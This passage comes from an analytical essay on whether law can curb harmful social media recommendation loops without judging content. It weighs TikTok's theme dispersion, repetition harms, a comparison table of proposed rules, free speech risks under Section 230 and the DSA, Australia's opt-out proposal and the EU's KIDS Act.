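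But whisky isn't speech, and here the legal objection is much stronger than the thought experiment. Masnick quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a social media service consists of other people's posts and that choosing how to present them is an editorial decision, so he calls the line between design and publication "illusory". A newspaper editor who moves a story from page 12 to the front page makes both a design choice and an editorial one.

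Goldman's argument applies to some features more than others. A notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever its content, and a ban on such notifications leaves every post available the next day. Ranking is different because its purpose is to decide which posts people see. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the harm lies in the loop, because ranking is the part of the loop that companies control most directly and the part that most resembles editing.

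### Harmless once, harmful in repetition

The best reply to Masnick is that a video that is harmless when seen once can do harm when it is the three-hundredth of its kind someone has seen that week. A rule about repetition would then regulate something that no single post contains. Environmental law often works this way. One lorry passing a school does little damage, but a town may limit the number of lorries, whatever they carry.

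The confidential TikTok document describes an extreme case of repetition involving Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who was among the users without dispersion and died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73 percent, an average of about 390 a day, had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10 percent broke the rules.

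A moderator who judged those permitted videos about sadness one at a time would have left them all up. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked about the document, TikTok said it invests in teams and systems that remove content that breaks its rules. Removing every video that broke the rules would still have left about 90 percent of that feed in place.

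But it would also have removed about 50 videos a day, including some that broke TikTok's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. Moderation also failed badly here. We can't tell from the record whether the permitted videos or the banned ones did more damage, or how much he was already looking for such material. And we can't infer from one death how often repetition harms other people.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed caused a particular injury, because Articles 34 and 35 concern risks. That makes a rule about repetition easier to enforce than a claim for damages. But the rule will do more good than harm only if repetition causes injury, and there is still little experimental evidence on repeated exposure over months.

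### Someone still has to choose the themes

The Commission's case also depends on content, even though it does not ask TikTok to remove any. A teenager who watched only tyre-repair lessons would be in a rabbit hole by the usual definition, but the Commission is worried about videos about sadness, isolation and body image. TikTok has to identify videos on those themes before it can space them out, and the Commission has to decide which themes are risky before it can judge whether the spacing is adequate.

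That classification will sometimes be wrong. A video that encourages a viewer to starve herself and a video about recovering from anorexia may use many of the same words. If the software treats them alike, dispersion will hide some recovery videos along with the harmful ones.

A regulator could avoid judging which themes are dangerous by applying the same limit to all of them, for instance by allowing no theme to fill more than a tenth of a feed. Someone would still have to decide which videos belong to the same theme. If the software counted break-ups, grief and loneliness as three themes, sad videos could fill 30 percent of the feed without breaking the limit. The limit would also affect someone who opens the app only to learn carpentry, because at least nine videos in ten would have to be about something else.

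The rules that regulators, states and companies have proposed or adopted differ in how much they require anyone to know about the videos.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Effect on the loop | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notifications in school hours | Meta's settlement | Children open the app less often | Nothing about the posts |
| Daily time limits | Meta's settlement | Less exposure to every theme | Nothing about the posts |
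| No infinite scroll | Commission, February | Probably less exposure to every theme | Nothing about the posts |
| No use of viewing time | Commission, November | Feed responds less to behaviour | Nothing about the posts |
| Same limit for every theme | Hypothetical | Repetition stops at the limit | Which posts are alike |
| Dispersion of selected themes | TikTok's own practice | Less repetition of those themes | Which themes are risky |
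| Controls on harmful material | Meta's settlement | None on the posts that remain | Which posts are harmful |

Law can therefore act on a loop without judging content, but such rules restrict useful loops along with harmful ones. A time limit, for example, applies equally to an hour of carpentry lessons and an hour of dieting videos. Restricting only the harmful loops requires some judgement about themes.

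Deciding that people should see a theme less often is still milder than banning it. Videos on the theme stay up, and the creator's followers and anyone who searches can still find them, so a mistake does less harm than a wrongful removal. The difference is smaller on TikTok than on a platform built around following, because TikTok creators depend on the For You feed to reach strangers.

### The risk to free speech

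Masnick's larger worry is that the design theory will spread beyond companies people dislike. Search engines rank results, email providers filter spam, and even showing a forum's newest posts first means choosing an order. He argues that if a jury can treat each of these as a product design, Section 230 will protect almost nothing. Meta can afford a five-week trial, but a bike shop with a forum could go bankrupt even if it won.

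The DSA's strictest duties don't pose that danger to small sites, because they apply only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. An American legislature could set a similar threshold. A court applying ordinary negligence law has no obvious way to do so.

Companies may also react to the threat of liability by suppressing more than the law requires. A platform that fears lawsuits over feeds full of videos about depression could try to show fewer of the worst sequences. Because that is difficult, it might instead demote everything that mentions depression, which is easy. A teenager looking for others with the same illness would then have trouble finding them, although no law required the company to hide anything.

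EU law has a partial safeguard for lawful speech. Article 34 counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, so a company that buries lawful speech has to count that as a risk too. A negligence trial has no equivalent, because the jury hears from the injured person and the company but not from the people whose posts the company might hide.

But the same article also covers civic debate and elections. A list of themes to show people less often is fairly easy to defend when it covers extreme dieting and the viewers are 14. It would be much more dangerous if a government added immigration or protests, even if every post on those subjects stayed online.

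The Kids Online Safety Act passed a U.S. Senate committee in August 2026. Reddick reports that it is unlikely to become law this session because lawmakers disagree about whether companies should have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Letting people switch the loop off

Australia has proposed a rule that avoids most of the free speech problem. Under "my feed, my way", platforms would have to let people opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see a feed centred on friends, family and pages they follow (eNCA, *Amusing or addictive*, 2026). No official would have to decide which themes were harmful, and people who like their recommendations could keep them.

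Few people might choose to turn off personalised recommendations. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only about 20 percent said they would. Lisa Harrison, who lectures in communication at Flinders University, expects people who opt out to find their new feed quieter. People deep in a rabbit hole may be especially reluctant to opt out, because the feed shows them what currently interests them most.

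Opting out also removes only part of the loop. People who switched the algorithm off in the X experiment kept following much the same kinds of accounts, and a student who opts out would still have classmates who haven't.

Besides the opt-out, Australia's proposal would make platforms responsible for protecting under-18s from pornography, bullying, and content that glorifies crime or encourages eating disorders. Unlike the opt-out, those duties would require judgements about content.

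The Commission would rather change what children get by default. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026 and partly inspired by the TikTok investigation, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. It would protect children who never open the settings, and nobody would have to judge a video's theme. But the word "solely" could make the rule easy to satisfy. Meta already combines engagement with predictions from user surveys when it ranks Facebook reels. A platform that gave such predictions 1 percent of the weight could argue that it complied, even though its feed would respond to children's behaviour almost exactly as before.
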